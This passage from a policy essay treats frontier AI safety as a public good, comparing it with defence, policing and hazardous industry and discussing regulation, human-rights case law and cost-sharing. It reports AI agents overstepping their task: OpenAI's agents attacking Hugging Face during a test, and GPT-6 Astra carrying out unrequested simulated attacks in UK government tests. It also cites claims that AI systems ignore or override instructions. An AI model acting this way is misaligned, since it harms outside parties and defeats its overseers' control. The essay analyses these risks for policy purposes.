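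*Certified Safe* (2024) retells this story and proposes approval rules for frontier AI, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed.

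Nobody yet has a complete list of what makes a frontier model safe, or reliable experiments for every item. A threshold based on computing power may also catch harmless models. A model can also do damage before its developer asks to release it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have prevented the attack. Partly for this reason, *Certified Safe* recommends oversight from early development onwards.

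Audits require less of the state, because outside specialists can check whether a developer does what it has promised or what the law requires. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may be lenient to keep the work. An audit's value also depends on the standard it applies, since a developer could pass by following every step of a poor safety plan.

Research funding suits knowledge that anyone can use once it is public. The state must still decide which research to fund, and officials may choose badly. Trout (2024) suggests letting developers guide the money through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many contributors. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the contributions from *n* developers, the project receives

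(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, if four developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that several developers find useful, which is a reasonable sign that it benefits more than one company. But developers could cheat by agreeing to support one another's projects. They may also prefer research that improves their products over research that protects outsiders.

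### Four arrangements in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute is an example of state production, because government staff test the models themselves. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. Trout (2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, which is more than 50 times as much.

The institute's work shows why a second set of tests is useful. OpenAI's own simulation with decoy targets had suggested that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stray from its task. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, and found that it carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The tests differed, so both results may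 be right, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had too good an impression of Astra. But the institute relies on developers for access and can't block a release. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI.

The European Union has more legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

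For a company with €50 billion in sales, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. That is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, but the Commission can impose the fine before one happens. It does have to detect the breach first, and poor information makes that difficult. The powers are also too new to have much of a record.

In the United States, outside scrutiny of AI developers doesn't depend entirely on their goodwill, because Illinois has an audit law. That law can have wide effects if developers would rather follow one procedure everywhere than a separate one for Illinois, but Congress could override it.

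The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

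Signing together may reassure each company that its rivals intend to take the same precautions. An assurance contract would also penalize companies that break the promise, but the accord has no penalty. A company that expects to gain by skipping precautions can still do so, unless its auditor notices and customers, investors or the government respond.

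## How AI safety compares with defence and policing

Governments raise taxes and run armies to provide national defence, rather than rely on voluntary promises like those in the White House accord. If AI safety is like defence, governments have a reason to treat it as seriously, but the comparison helps only if defence is as much a public good as economists usually assume.

### How public defence is

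Adam Smith gave the state three main duties, the first two of which were to defend the country and to maintain an impartial system of justice. Anomaly describes all three as the supply of public goods. Economists have since used defence as an example so often that *National Goods Versus Public Goods* (1990) calls further citations "almost not worth citing". Defence is a public good because an army that keeps invaders out protects everyone inside the border, including people who pay no tax, and a newborn child takes no protection away from anyone else.

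Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO, where countries share the good. Each country stops buying defence when any more would cost more than it is worth to that country. It ignores the value to its allies, so the alliance buys too little.

Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions of troops on its own and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys ten. Little Atlantis now has more protection than it would have paid for, so it buys none. In practice the split is less extreme, because free protection leaves the smaller country with money to spare, some of which it may spend on defence.

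If the theory is right, larger members should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this for 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the correlation between a country's rank in size and its rank in share of income spent on defence was 0.49, which chance alone would seldom produce.

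Portugal was the main exception, since it had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Portugal also used its forces against the independence movement in Angola, a purpose its allies did not share. Without Portugal the correlation rises to 0.73, though excluding a case after seeing that it doesn't fit is weak evidence.

The theory assumes that every ally enjoys defence in full, which is more accurate for some kinds of defence than for others. In a footnote, Olson and Zeckhauser observe that the same force can defend more people without making anyone less safe, but that more land usually needs more forces if fighting starts. A threat to retaliate can cover a new ally at almost no cost, but troops have to spread out to cover a longer border. If ten divisions guard 500 kilometres of border, each has 50 kilometres to hold, and a new ally with another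 250 kilometres raises that to 75. *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975) concludes that some defence spending is therefore an impure public good, because it can be divided and people can be excluded from it.

Defence is a public good within the area that a state chooses to defend. An army can't defend one house in a street and let an invader have the house next door, but a government can decide not to fight for a remote island, or put all its air defences around the capital. Leaving people out is possible but may be unwise, since an enemy grows stronger with each place it takes. For that reason, Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that a large country can credibly threaten to abandon a small ally.

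### Patrols and private guards

Policing is only partly a public good. If burglars expect the police to catch them, everyone in the town is safer, including visitors, and that shared safety is a public good. But an officer's time is not a public good, because a patrol car answering a call in one district cannot answer another across town.

A police force could also refuse to help anyone who hadn't paid a subscription. Police answer calls from non-payers because law or policy requires it, which makes their help a publicised good. Private companies sell protection to subscribers on a large scale. Claassen's *The Marketization of Security Services* gives figures of 1.5 million private security workers and 828,000 police in the United States, and 1.1 million private security workers and 1.5 million police in the European Union. These figures are about two decades old or more. Police numbers had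 grown too, so Claassen thinks the private companies mostly met new demand instead of replacing the police.

A post on Econlib argues against public protection from cyberattacks. According to the post, no public good is involved because companies that fear hackers can protect themselves, just as companies that fear thieves hire guards and install alarms. The post responds to a warning that a foreign government could plant malicious code in a city's electricity system and threaten to trigger it whenever the United States used its armed forces abroad.

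A company can be left to buy its own protection against a thief who steals only from it. But a power company would probably buy too little protection for the electricity system, because it would bear only part of the harm from a blackout. Hospitals and households would bear much of the rest, and the threat of a blackout would constrain the whole country.

Private precautions can also change other people's risks. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* gives the example of a company that moves its office to the suburbs to avoid a terrorist attack. The move affects the safety of those who stay in the city, much as one driver's choice of road affects the traffic for others.

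### Force, equality and trust

People can buy so much protection privately that the case for public policing has to rest partly on something other than its being a public good, such as concerns about the use of force. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a stateless society in which people buy protection from competing agencies. When the customers of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. He argued that a single system of protection would eventually prevail in each area and become something like a state.

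Claassen doubts that this is inevitable. He draws on Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia, which describes mafia groups as businesses that sell protection. These groups have remained small and numerous since the nineteenth century, partly because a group that protected everybody would be supplying a public good, which its clients could enjoy without paying.

Claassen objects to a market in protection because it produces violence. A reputation for violence attracts customers to a protection agency, and the agency can create the danger it is paid to remove. In eighteenth-century England and America, agencies recovered stolen goods for a percentage of their value, which encouraged them to make deals with the thieves. A state monopoly of force does not solve the problem by itself, because a ruler can be as cruel as a gangster. Claassen considers the monopoly legitimate only if the law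 binds the people who use force, the community can hold them to account, and independent courts can check them. Agencies competing for customers can't meet these conditions.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the argument matters for AI. The agents worked partly through outsiders' systems, so if Hugging Face had struck back at the machines attacking it, it could have harmed innocent people. It also didn't yet know who was responsible. A court can require evidence before the police seize a computer, but a company defending itself may act without any.

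Claassen argues instead that everyone has a claim to basic protection, whether or not they can pay, because people need to be safe from attack before they can pursue any plan of life. He would therefore have the state guarantee everyone a minimum and let people buy more, as long as the private market does not undermine that minimum. For AI, this argument would support public help for a small hospital that can't afford a security team, even though the help is a private good.

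Loader and Walker (2001), in *Policing as a Public Good*, combine several reasons for linking police and state, including the monopoly of force and the guarantee that everyone gets protection. They also add a social reason. In *Civilizing Security*, they call security a valuable public good and the state indispensable to it, but they mean more by "public good" than economists do. A review in E-International Relations says they see security as a "thick" public good, which both depends on trust and solidarity and helps to create them. For example, people who trust the police are more likely to report a crime, which helps the police keep order and so preserves that trust.

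In cybersecurity, too, a company that expects help instead of blame may report a break-in sooner, so that others can protect themselves. But this trust can't replace working safeguards. In *Safety and security*, Waldron accepts that security has a communal side, but replies to Loader and Walker that it must remain based on the physical safety of individuals.

### Whose security

Waldron calls the economists' description of security as a public good "a bit of a cheat". Everyone in a country that nobody attacks does live in a country that nobody attacks, but this is true by definition. It leaves open how safe each person is. He gives three reasons why the answer can differ from one person to the next:

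- **Exposure:** in Israel, poor people who had to travel by bus were more exposed to bombings than people who could avoid buses.
- **Priorities:** a government may act against the threats that some people face and neglect the threats to others.
- **Harm from protection itself:** if the police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, people who happen to fit the description become less safe.

He grants that some protection is shared. Breaking up a terrorist cell that attacks large targets or preventing an engineered pandemic makes many people safer at once, and none of them uses up the benefit. A team that helps organisations recover from attacks is more like a bus patrol, because it has to choose where to go first.

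This raises the separate question of how security should be distributed. Suppose two regions each have a million people, and attacks kill ten people a year in each. One programme would reduce the deaths to six in each region, a total of twelve. Another would reduce them to one in the richer region and leave ten in the poorer, a total of eleven. A government that only counts lives would choose the second programme. Waldron asks whether security should instead be a basic right, with a minimum for everybody, or a good that the state must share out justly. He leaves the question open, and Samuelson's condition can't answer it because it adds up benefits regardless of who receives them.

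AI safety programmes face the same choice about whom to protect. A fund for repairing software might protect the most people per dollar by concentrating on programs that large banks use, but this would leave clinics with old equipment exposed. Calling the whole effort a public good would hide that choice.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares AI safety with defence and policing, and also with hazardous industry, such as nuclear power or a factory that pollutes.

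| | Defence | Policing | AI safety | Hazardous industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who benefits** | Everyone in the defended area | Everyone from general order, one caller from a patrol | Everyone from preventing a catastrophe, one victim from help after an attack | Everyone the accident or pollution could reach |
| **Source of the threat** | Foreign enemies | Criminals | Developers' own systems, people who misuse them, and thieves | The operator's own plant |
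| **Who has the expertise** | Mostly the state and its suppliers | Mostly the police | Mostly developers | Mostly operators, with specialist regulators |
| **Need for force** | Central | Frequent, at least as a threat | Rare, except against attackers and people who defy the rules | Rare |
| **Evidence that it works** | No attack, which may have other causes | Crime figures | Tests and near misses | Measurements and inspections |

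Protection from the worst AI harms is at least as much a public good as defence. A government can abandon an island to an invader, but a developer that prevents a worldwide loss of control over AI cannot exclude the island's residents from the benefit. Both kinds of protection are still public goods even though they depend on scarce inputs, such as soldiers and expert reviewers, who can't be in two places at once.

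The comparison with defence is weakest on the source of the threat. An invader wants to do harm, so an army can only deter or defeat it. A developer usually doesn't want its models to hurt anyone, and it can reduce the danger before it reaches anyone else. In July, OpenAI could stop its own agents without an army or a police force. The comparison with defence and policing works better when a criminal uses AI to attack a bank or a foreign state steals a model, because these attackers look for ways round each new safeguard.

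AI safety also differs from defence in who has the expertise. A state can train its own army officers, but most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. This is more of a problem for state production than for state provision. A government can require a developer to contain its agents even if it couldn't build them itself, although it needs some experts of its own to check that the developer has done so. On a few subjects, such as foreign espionage, security agencies probably know more than developers do.

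Most AI safety work involves little force, and testing a model or repairing a browser involves none. The state's monopoly on force is therefore a good argument for public control of arrests, seizures and retaliation, but a poor one for public control of research. Force still matters as a backstop, because a rule against training a dangerous model has little effect if nobody can make a developer obey it.

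It is also hard to tell whether anyone has supplied protection against a rare catastrophe. Police can see within months whether burglaries have fallen, though not always why. But if the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one. If a safety programme cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent a year, that chance rises to 99 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence that the programme works.

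Nuclear deterrence has the same difficulty, since the absence of war may only mean that nobody planned to start one. In each case a government or a company can fail for years without the public noticing. This matters even if no disaster happens. Waldron argues that people are secure only if they have some assurance of safety in advance, because they make long-term plans that depend on it. For AI, published reports of near misses and independent test results can provide part of that assurance.

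### The case for treating developers like hazardous industry

A company that runs a nuclear plant creates a risk for people nearby. It also builds the containment, trains the staff and pays for both, along with any insurance the law requires. The state sets limits, inspects the plant and can shut it down. Pollution control often works the same way, with the government limiting a factory's emissions and the owner buying the filter.

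In both cases the state ensures that safety is provided but leaves others to produce it. This arrangement fits the July attack better than a comparison with war does, because OpenAI was best placed to contain the danger at its source. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models already follow this pattern.

AI safety also differs from defence in who should pay for it. Taxpayers fund armies because they did not create the enemy and can't charge it for their defence. If they also paid to contain a company's AI agents, the company could sell its product for less than its full cost to society, and it would have a weaker incentive to design agents that need less containment. Charging the developer for containment would preserve that incentive.

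Regulation alone leaves gaps, however. Geistfeld points out in *The Tort Entitlement to Physical Security as the Distributive Basis* that protection from risks created by others depends on a combination of regulation, criminal law and tort law, under which victims sue for harm. If nobody coordinates the three, a government can't ensure that people are adequately safe from all the risks combined. For example, a safety regulator might leave stolen AI models to the police while the police assume the regulator has made theft impossible.

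Frontier AI is harder to regulate than a power plant. Inspectors can measure the sulphur in a chimney or the radiation at a plant's fence, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will escape. Tests of the same model can give very different impressions, as those by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute did for GPT-6 Astra. Rules for AI therefore have to rely more on judgement, and developers will have more room to dispute them.

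An AI model is a set of files that can be copied, whereas a power plant stays where it is. A thief who copies the files can run the model on other machines, where its developer can't switch it off. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up the same control on purpose. Once others have copies, shutting down the original operator achieves much less than shutting down a plant.

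We expect a power company to pay for fences and guards, but not to fight off a foreign army. AI developers should likewise pay to prevent ordinary break-ins, but RAND's finding on security suggests that they can't hold off the most capable states alone, so protecting them from a major power's intelligence services is partly the state's job.

Hazardous industry is the better model for testing, containment and release, because the developer controls all three. Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI than factory pollution is, because a fine can correct a factory that emits too much smoke for a month but cannot undo a catastrophe. Defence and policing are better models when an attacker is involved.

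### What a security label adds

Treating AI safety as national security could bring in far more money. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, a little more than the average of 8.1 per cent of GDP that Jones calculates should be spent to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The two figures measure different things, but the American one shows that a democracy can spend on that scale when it believes it faces a serious enough enemy.

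Fear of an enemy can also reduce free riding. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain did not cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944, although American mobilisation was giving it increasing free protection. They suggest that countries in all-out war may put nearly all extra resources into defence. Spending for selfish reasons can also protect others. If a government looks for flaws in its own military's software and reports what it finds, it will protect everyone else who uses the same programs.

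That condition is a weak point because security agencies tend to keep secrets. A classified finding about a dangerous model is at best a club good, available only to officials. Maintainers can't repair a flaw they don't know about. Secrecy also makes it even harder for the public to know whether anyone is protecting them.

A security label also gives officials more authority. This helps them catch spies and stop criminals, but Loader and Walker concede that the state meddles, takes sides and has often been a bully. They conclude that democracies must also civilise the state's own power. Suppose a government ordered developers to report everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses. Most people would lose nothing and might gain a little safety, but biology students could be investigated. Waldron advises asking whose liberty and whose security each measure changes, instead of assuming that everyone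 trades a little liberty for a little security.

Public fear is an unreliable guide to how far such powers should go. Waldron imagines Americans in 2006 whose level of fear about terrorism would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. He thinks a government shouldn't dismiss such fear, since living in fear is itself a loss of security, but calming it could mean harming innocent people. Public fear could mislead governments about AI in the same way, because few voters can judge the risks for themselves.

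The most serious danger is an arms race. Because the same model can find flaws in anyone's software, a rival country can't easily tell a defensive programme from preparation for an attack. A government that presents AI as a contest with an enemy may also make its own developers more willing to take risks to win, as greater enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A policy meant to protect a country could then increase the danger to it. Rules modelled on those for hazardous industries carry less of this risk, because limiting a country's own developers threatens nobody abroad.

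## Whether the state owes its people protection

Rules like those for nuclear plants may be a good way to make frontier AI safer, but a government might still be free to decide against them. Whether it is depends on which of four claims is true. A council in a valley that floods can illustrate them:

1. The state may act. The council does nothing wrong if it taxes residents to build a flood wall.
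2. The state has a reason to act. The wall is worth more than it costs, which counts in its favour, though the council may decide to build a school instead.
3. The state must act. The council does wrong if it could build the wall and leaves the valley exposed.
4. The state owes it to each person to act. If the council does nothing, it wrongs each resident individually, and any of them can demand the wall or an explanation.

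The public-goods argument supports the claims that the state may act and that it has a reason to. If everyone would gain from a safeguard that nobody will buy alone, that gain is a reason to impose a tax and helps to justify it. But a government does not always do wrong when it passes up a gain. If a city declined to build a concert hall that its residents valued at more than its cost, they could call the decision foolish without claiming that the city had wronged them.

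The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economists Adam Smith, who counted public works among the duties of the sovereign, and John Stuart Mill, who called building lighthouses "a proper office of government". Both argued that no private builder could recover the cost. That explains why private builders don't do the work, but it doesn't show that the state has a duty to do it.

In *Public goods: why government should provide them*, De Jongh (2021) describes a related difficulty raised by the political theorist Richard Tuck. If people neglect public goods because one contribution hardly matters, officials have the same excuse, since one official's failure to collect taxes hardly matters either. Self-interest therefore can't explain why officials would do their part, but a duty could.

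### If protection were for sale

Many goods that states provide would be worth providing even if they weren't public goods. In *Public Good Fairness*, Patten makes this point about law and order, public health and a clean environment. Their being public goods explains why private suppliers would provide too little of them, but not why anyone should provide them at all.

Patten calls a good essential if a justification of this kind is strong enough to warrant making everyone share the cost, including people who don't value the good. Other goods are discretionary, meaning that some people simply want them. The boundary is open to dispute. Someone might defend public fireworks as essential because they encourage patriotism, which strengthens the solidarity that a just society needs, but others would find that argument too weak.

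Protection from an engineered pandemic or a worldwide loss of control over AI is about as essential as a good can be, because people have to be alive to pursue anything else. Making chatbots more polite is less essential, and a grant for it is closer to public funding for a fireworks display.

Suppose a company sold an injection for $5,000 that protected its buyer, and nobody else, from every engineered virus. Protection would then be a private good, and the public-goods argument for the state to provide it would disappear. But people without $5,000 could still die in an outbreak. If the state owed them protection before the injection existed, it is hard to see why the injection would end that duty.

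If people could buy an injection that protected them from a loss of control over AI, the state could meet its duty by giving them the money for it. A state that had already given everyone a fair income would arguably owe nothing more to adults who understand the risk, since they could choose whether to buy. That reasoning does not extend to children whose parents refuse. In reality nobody can buy such protection, so cash would not help and the state would have to lower the risk for everyone at once.

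Patten also argues that a just state should sometimes provide discretionary goods. People whose plans depend only on private goods can buy what they need, while those who want a public good depend on others to contribute. Without the state's help, they may lack a fair opportunity to live as they wish. On this view, a government might have to act on AI even if safety were only something many citizens happened to want. But fairness also applies to citizens who want new medicines and faster growth. The case for AI safety is stronger if it is based on survival.

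### Obedience, rights and equal concern

Thomas Hobbes offered the best-known reason why a state must protect its people. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people submit to a sovereign to escape a condition in which everybody fears violent death, and that they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Protection is therefore the purpose of the state, and a government that could no longer protect its people, because of an invader or AI systems that nobody could control, would lose its claim to obedience.

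The exchange of obedience for protection gives citizens less than it seems to. In Hobbes's account, subjects make the agreement with one another, and the sovereign is not a party to it. Hobbes thought the sovereign must keep the people safe but answers for this only to God, and so does not owe it to them. Withdrawing obedience is also a poor remedy, because it comes too late after a catastrophe and is too drastic a response to a missed inspection.

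A right to life or bodily safety belongs to each person, so it is a better basis for a duty owed to each person. Nearly everyone agrees that such a right forbids the state to kill people without justification. Whether it also creates a positive obligation, a duty to protect them, is a harder question. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that it does, because a right to physical security means little unless somebody is obliged to stop attackers, and stopping them takes police, courts and taxes.

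A libertarian might reply that rights forbid people to harm others but don't oblige anyone to pay for a rescue. But a developer that exposes strangers to a serious risk without their consent may be violating their rights. Stopping the developer would then be closer to stopping an assault than to rescuing someone.

No state can owe its people a life without risk. A safety rule that delays a medicine can endanger the patients who need it, and they have a right to life too. So each person can claim only reasonable precautions, and the right to life doesn't determine how many precautions are reasonable.

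Equal concern helps to decide who should receive protection. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a government must treat the life of each person it governs as equally important. A government that repaired the software of large banks but not that of small clinics would have to justify the choice to the clinics' patients. De Jongh bases part of the case for public goods on equality between citizens. Equality alone would allow a government to protect nobody, but a government that failed to reduce everyone's risk of death when it could do so cheaply would not be showing concern for anyone.

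### What courts require

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including the UK. Article 2 protects the right to life, and the court has long held that it requires states to take positive steps to protect life.

*Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, shot and wounded him, and killed his father. The police had received reports about the teacher for months before the shootings. The court held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from another person's criminal acts and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The family lost this part of the case because the court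 found no point at which the police should have known that lives were in immediate danger.

*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a 1993 methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger almost two years earlier. The court found a violation of Article 2. It held that states must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, through rules on licensing, operation and supervision that compel those in charge to take practical precautions. People living nearby must also be able to learn about the risk. The court noted that a gas extraction system could have been effective without excessive cost.

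In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more dangerous for them. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life. It required states to set targets and a timetable for cutting emissions, and to update them using the best available evidence. It rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it allowed the association to sue.

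The US Supreme Court took a very different approach in *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received reports of abuse for two years. By six votes to three, the court held that the constitutional ban on depriving people of life or liberty without due process limits the state's own actions. It doesn't require the state to protect people from private violence unless the state has prevented them from protecting themselves, as it does with prisoners.

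| Case | What must the state know? | How near must the risk be? | How much discretion remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | That an identified person is in danger, or enough that it ought to know | Real and immediate | A choice among reasonable steps |
| *Öneryıldız* | That an activity endangers life | Present in the activity, with no named victim or date | A choice of means, but the rules must be effective |
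| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | What the best available science shows | Serious, even if the worst effects are decades away | Little over whether to set adequate targets, much over how to meet them |
| *DeShaney* | Knowledge alone creates no duty | Even immediate danger creates no duty | Almost complete |

None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to AI is partly guesswork. *Osman* would matter if intelligence officers learned that a criminal was about to use AI to cut the power to a particular hospital. It offers little help against a loss of control over an AI system that might harm anyone at an unknown time.

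*Öneryıldız* fits frontier AI better, and its requirement that the state knew of the risk may be easy to meet in Britain. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If a disaster followed, the government could hardly claim that it had not known of the risk after receiving this letter.

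The experts in Istanbul, however, had identified a particular gas at a particular site, and engineers knew how to remove it. The institute was warning about systems that nobody had built yet and for which no safeguard is known to work. A court could therefore more easily fault a government for lacking a system of testing and incident reporting than for failing to prevent a particular catastrophe.

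According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British government has budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A European court would probably let the government choose between such measures. But Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to help evaluate their models. The court in *Öneryıldız* expected compulsory precautions, so this reliance on voluntary cooperation is the weak point.

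*KlimaSeniorinnen* deals with a risk that, like the worst AI risks, threatens nearly everyone and has many contributors. The court rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter, so a government might struggle to excuse inaction on AI by pointing to developers elsewhere. The comparison is weaker for targets, because a government can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and scientists broadly agree on their effect on the climate, but nobody has a similar measure of AI risk. The court also emphasised how much climate change differs from other environmental hazards, so it might not extend its reasoning to AI.

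In the United States, a government that knew a private company was about to release a dangerous model would probably not violate the Constitution by doing nothing. Congress or a state legislature could create a duty to act by passing a law. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *DeShaney*, argued that inaction can still make people worse off. Neighbours and doctors had left Joshua's safety to the county because it had a programme for protecting children. Similarly, if a government announces that it tests AI models, companies and the public may take fewer precautions.

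The majority noted that the county had not created the danger to Joshua. Many lower federal courts have since allowed some claims against officials who create or increase a danger, although these are hard to win. State production therefore carries a legal risk that regulation does not. If a model escaped from a government laboratory, the government could not call the harm private violence. The majority also said that a state may not selectively deny protection to minorities it dislikes, which is a narrow version of equal concern.

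### The British case for an AI bill

Human rights can support a duty to regulate AI whether or not safety is a public good, because a person whose rights an AI system violates has a complaint even if the system harms nobody else. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took this approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). The committee focuses on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy, and concludes that the government "must act to protect these fundamental rights". Its examples include AI used to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

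The committee's main criticism of current law is that it places the burden on users of AI systems and not on designers. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that this happens because UK law applies mainly when someone uses a system. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block one that is too dangerous. The committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent harm. It calls for an AI bill that would ban some uses, require advance approval for others that pose a high risk, and impose a duty of due diligence on companies from design to use. A single independent regulator would enforce it.

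Some of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposals go well beyond discrimination and privacy. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing, and to prohibit the development of very powerful AI that might evade human control. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* adds that the committee cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

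The three rights the committee focuses on support its proposals on everyday decisions better than they support a ban on the most powerful AI. A right to a remedy is of little use to someone the harm has killed. The case for a ban has to rest on the right to life and on evidence that the danger is serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of such systems.

Not everyone who gave evidence thought a new law was necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". This view supports enforcing existing law before replacing it, but data protection law does little to make a developer contain an AI agent that attacks other companies' systems.

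In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and said that it was considering the full range of possible interventions. A priority is weaker than an obligation, since a government can change its priorities. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November, but the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that it still had not arrived.

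### Who owes the money

If the state must protect people, somebody has to pay for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who accept restrictions for the sake of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies to anyone who has accepted the benefits of a just scheme. If one of 100 households protected by a flood wall keeps its $180 share, the wall will be hardly any lower, but on this view the household wrongly takes advantage of the 99 that paid.

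Robert Nozick attacked this principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day running it, with music, stories and news. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for. His objection is particularly serious for public goods. Nobody can refuse a non-excludable good, so receiving it doesn't show that people accept it. Rawls himself came to doubt that fair play could bind citizens in general.

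George Klosko replied that some goods are so important that we may presume everyone wants them. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he argued that people can owe a contribution without having consented if the good is worth what it requires of them, almost anyone would need it to live an acceptable life, and the scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly. Defence and law and order can meet these conditions, unlike music from a loudspeaker.

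Almost everyone clearly needs protection from a pandemic or a worldwide loss of control over AI. It is harder to establish whether a particular programme is worth its cost. Suppose a programme costs each person $60, and people value preventing a death at $10 million. If it lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, it is worth $100 to each of them and passes Klosko's test, but if it lowers the risk by only 1 in a million, it is worth $10 and fails.

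Someone who thinks AI risk is a fantasy therefore has a better objection than Nozick's listener. The sceptic wants to stay alive as much as anyone but denies that the programme helps. Under Klosko's argument, the sceptic has a duty to pay only if the evidence for the programme is reasonably good, so independent testing matters to the fairness of the tax as well as to safety.

How to divide the cost also depends on whether the good is essential. Patten describes a principle that Rawls adopted from the economist Knut Wicksell for discretionary goods, which requires that everyone who pays gain more than they contribute. Under that principle, the state couldn't charge someone who placed no value on AI safety. For essential goods, the state can set taxes by another standard, such as ability to pay, and charge that person too.

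Developers should still pay first for the risks they create. If a man keeps a tiger in his garden, his neighbours benefit from a strong cage, but he can't appeal to fair play to make them pay for it, because they wouldn't need the cage without the tiger. Similarly, containing OpenAI's agents in July would have spared Hugging Face a harm, but wouldn't have made it better off than it was before OpenAI began its test.

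Fair play also applies more easily between developers than between citizens. If a developer delays a model to make it safer, and this prevents an accident that would have damaged the whole industry, its rivals benefit from its sacrifice. Hart's principle would require those rivals to show similar restraint. They can't easily use Nozick's objection, because they chose to enter the business, whereas nobody chooses to live in a world with frontier AI.

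Taxpayers still have to cover the costs that developers can't, such as damage that exceeds a company's wealth and much of the defence against foreign states and criminals. But taxpayers also gain from AI through better medicines and cheaper services, so asking them to pay part of the cost is not unfair.

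## How countries' efforts combine when the risk crosses borders

A government can make its own taxpayers and developers pay for AI safety, but it can't tax or regulate people in another country. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and is worth $4 billion to each of ten countries. If the ten were provinces of one state, its government could collect $1 billion from each, and all of them would gain. As separate states, each can refuse to pay and still benefit from whatever the others buy. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and most treaties let members leave. According to AI Impacts, countries supply many global public goods only in part or not at all because there is no world government.

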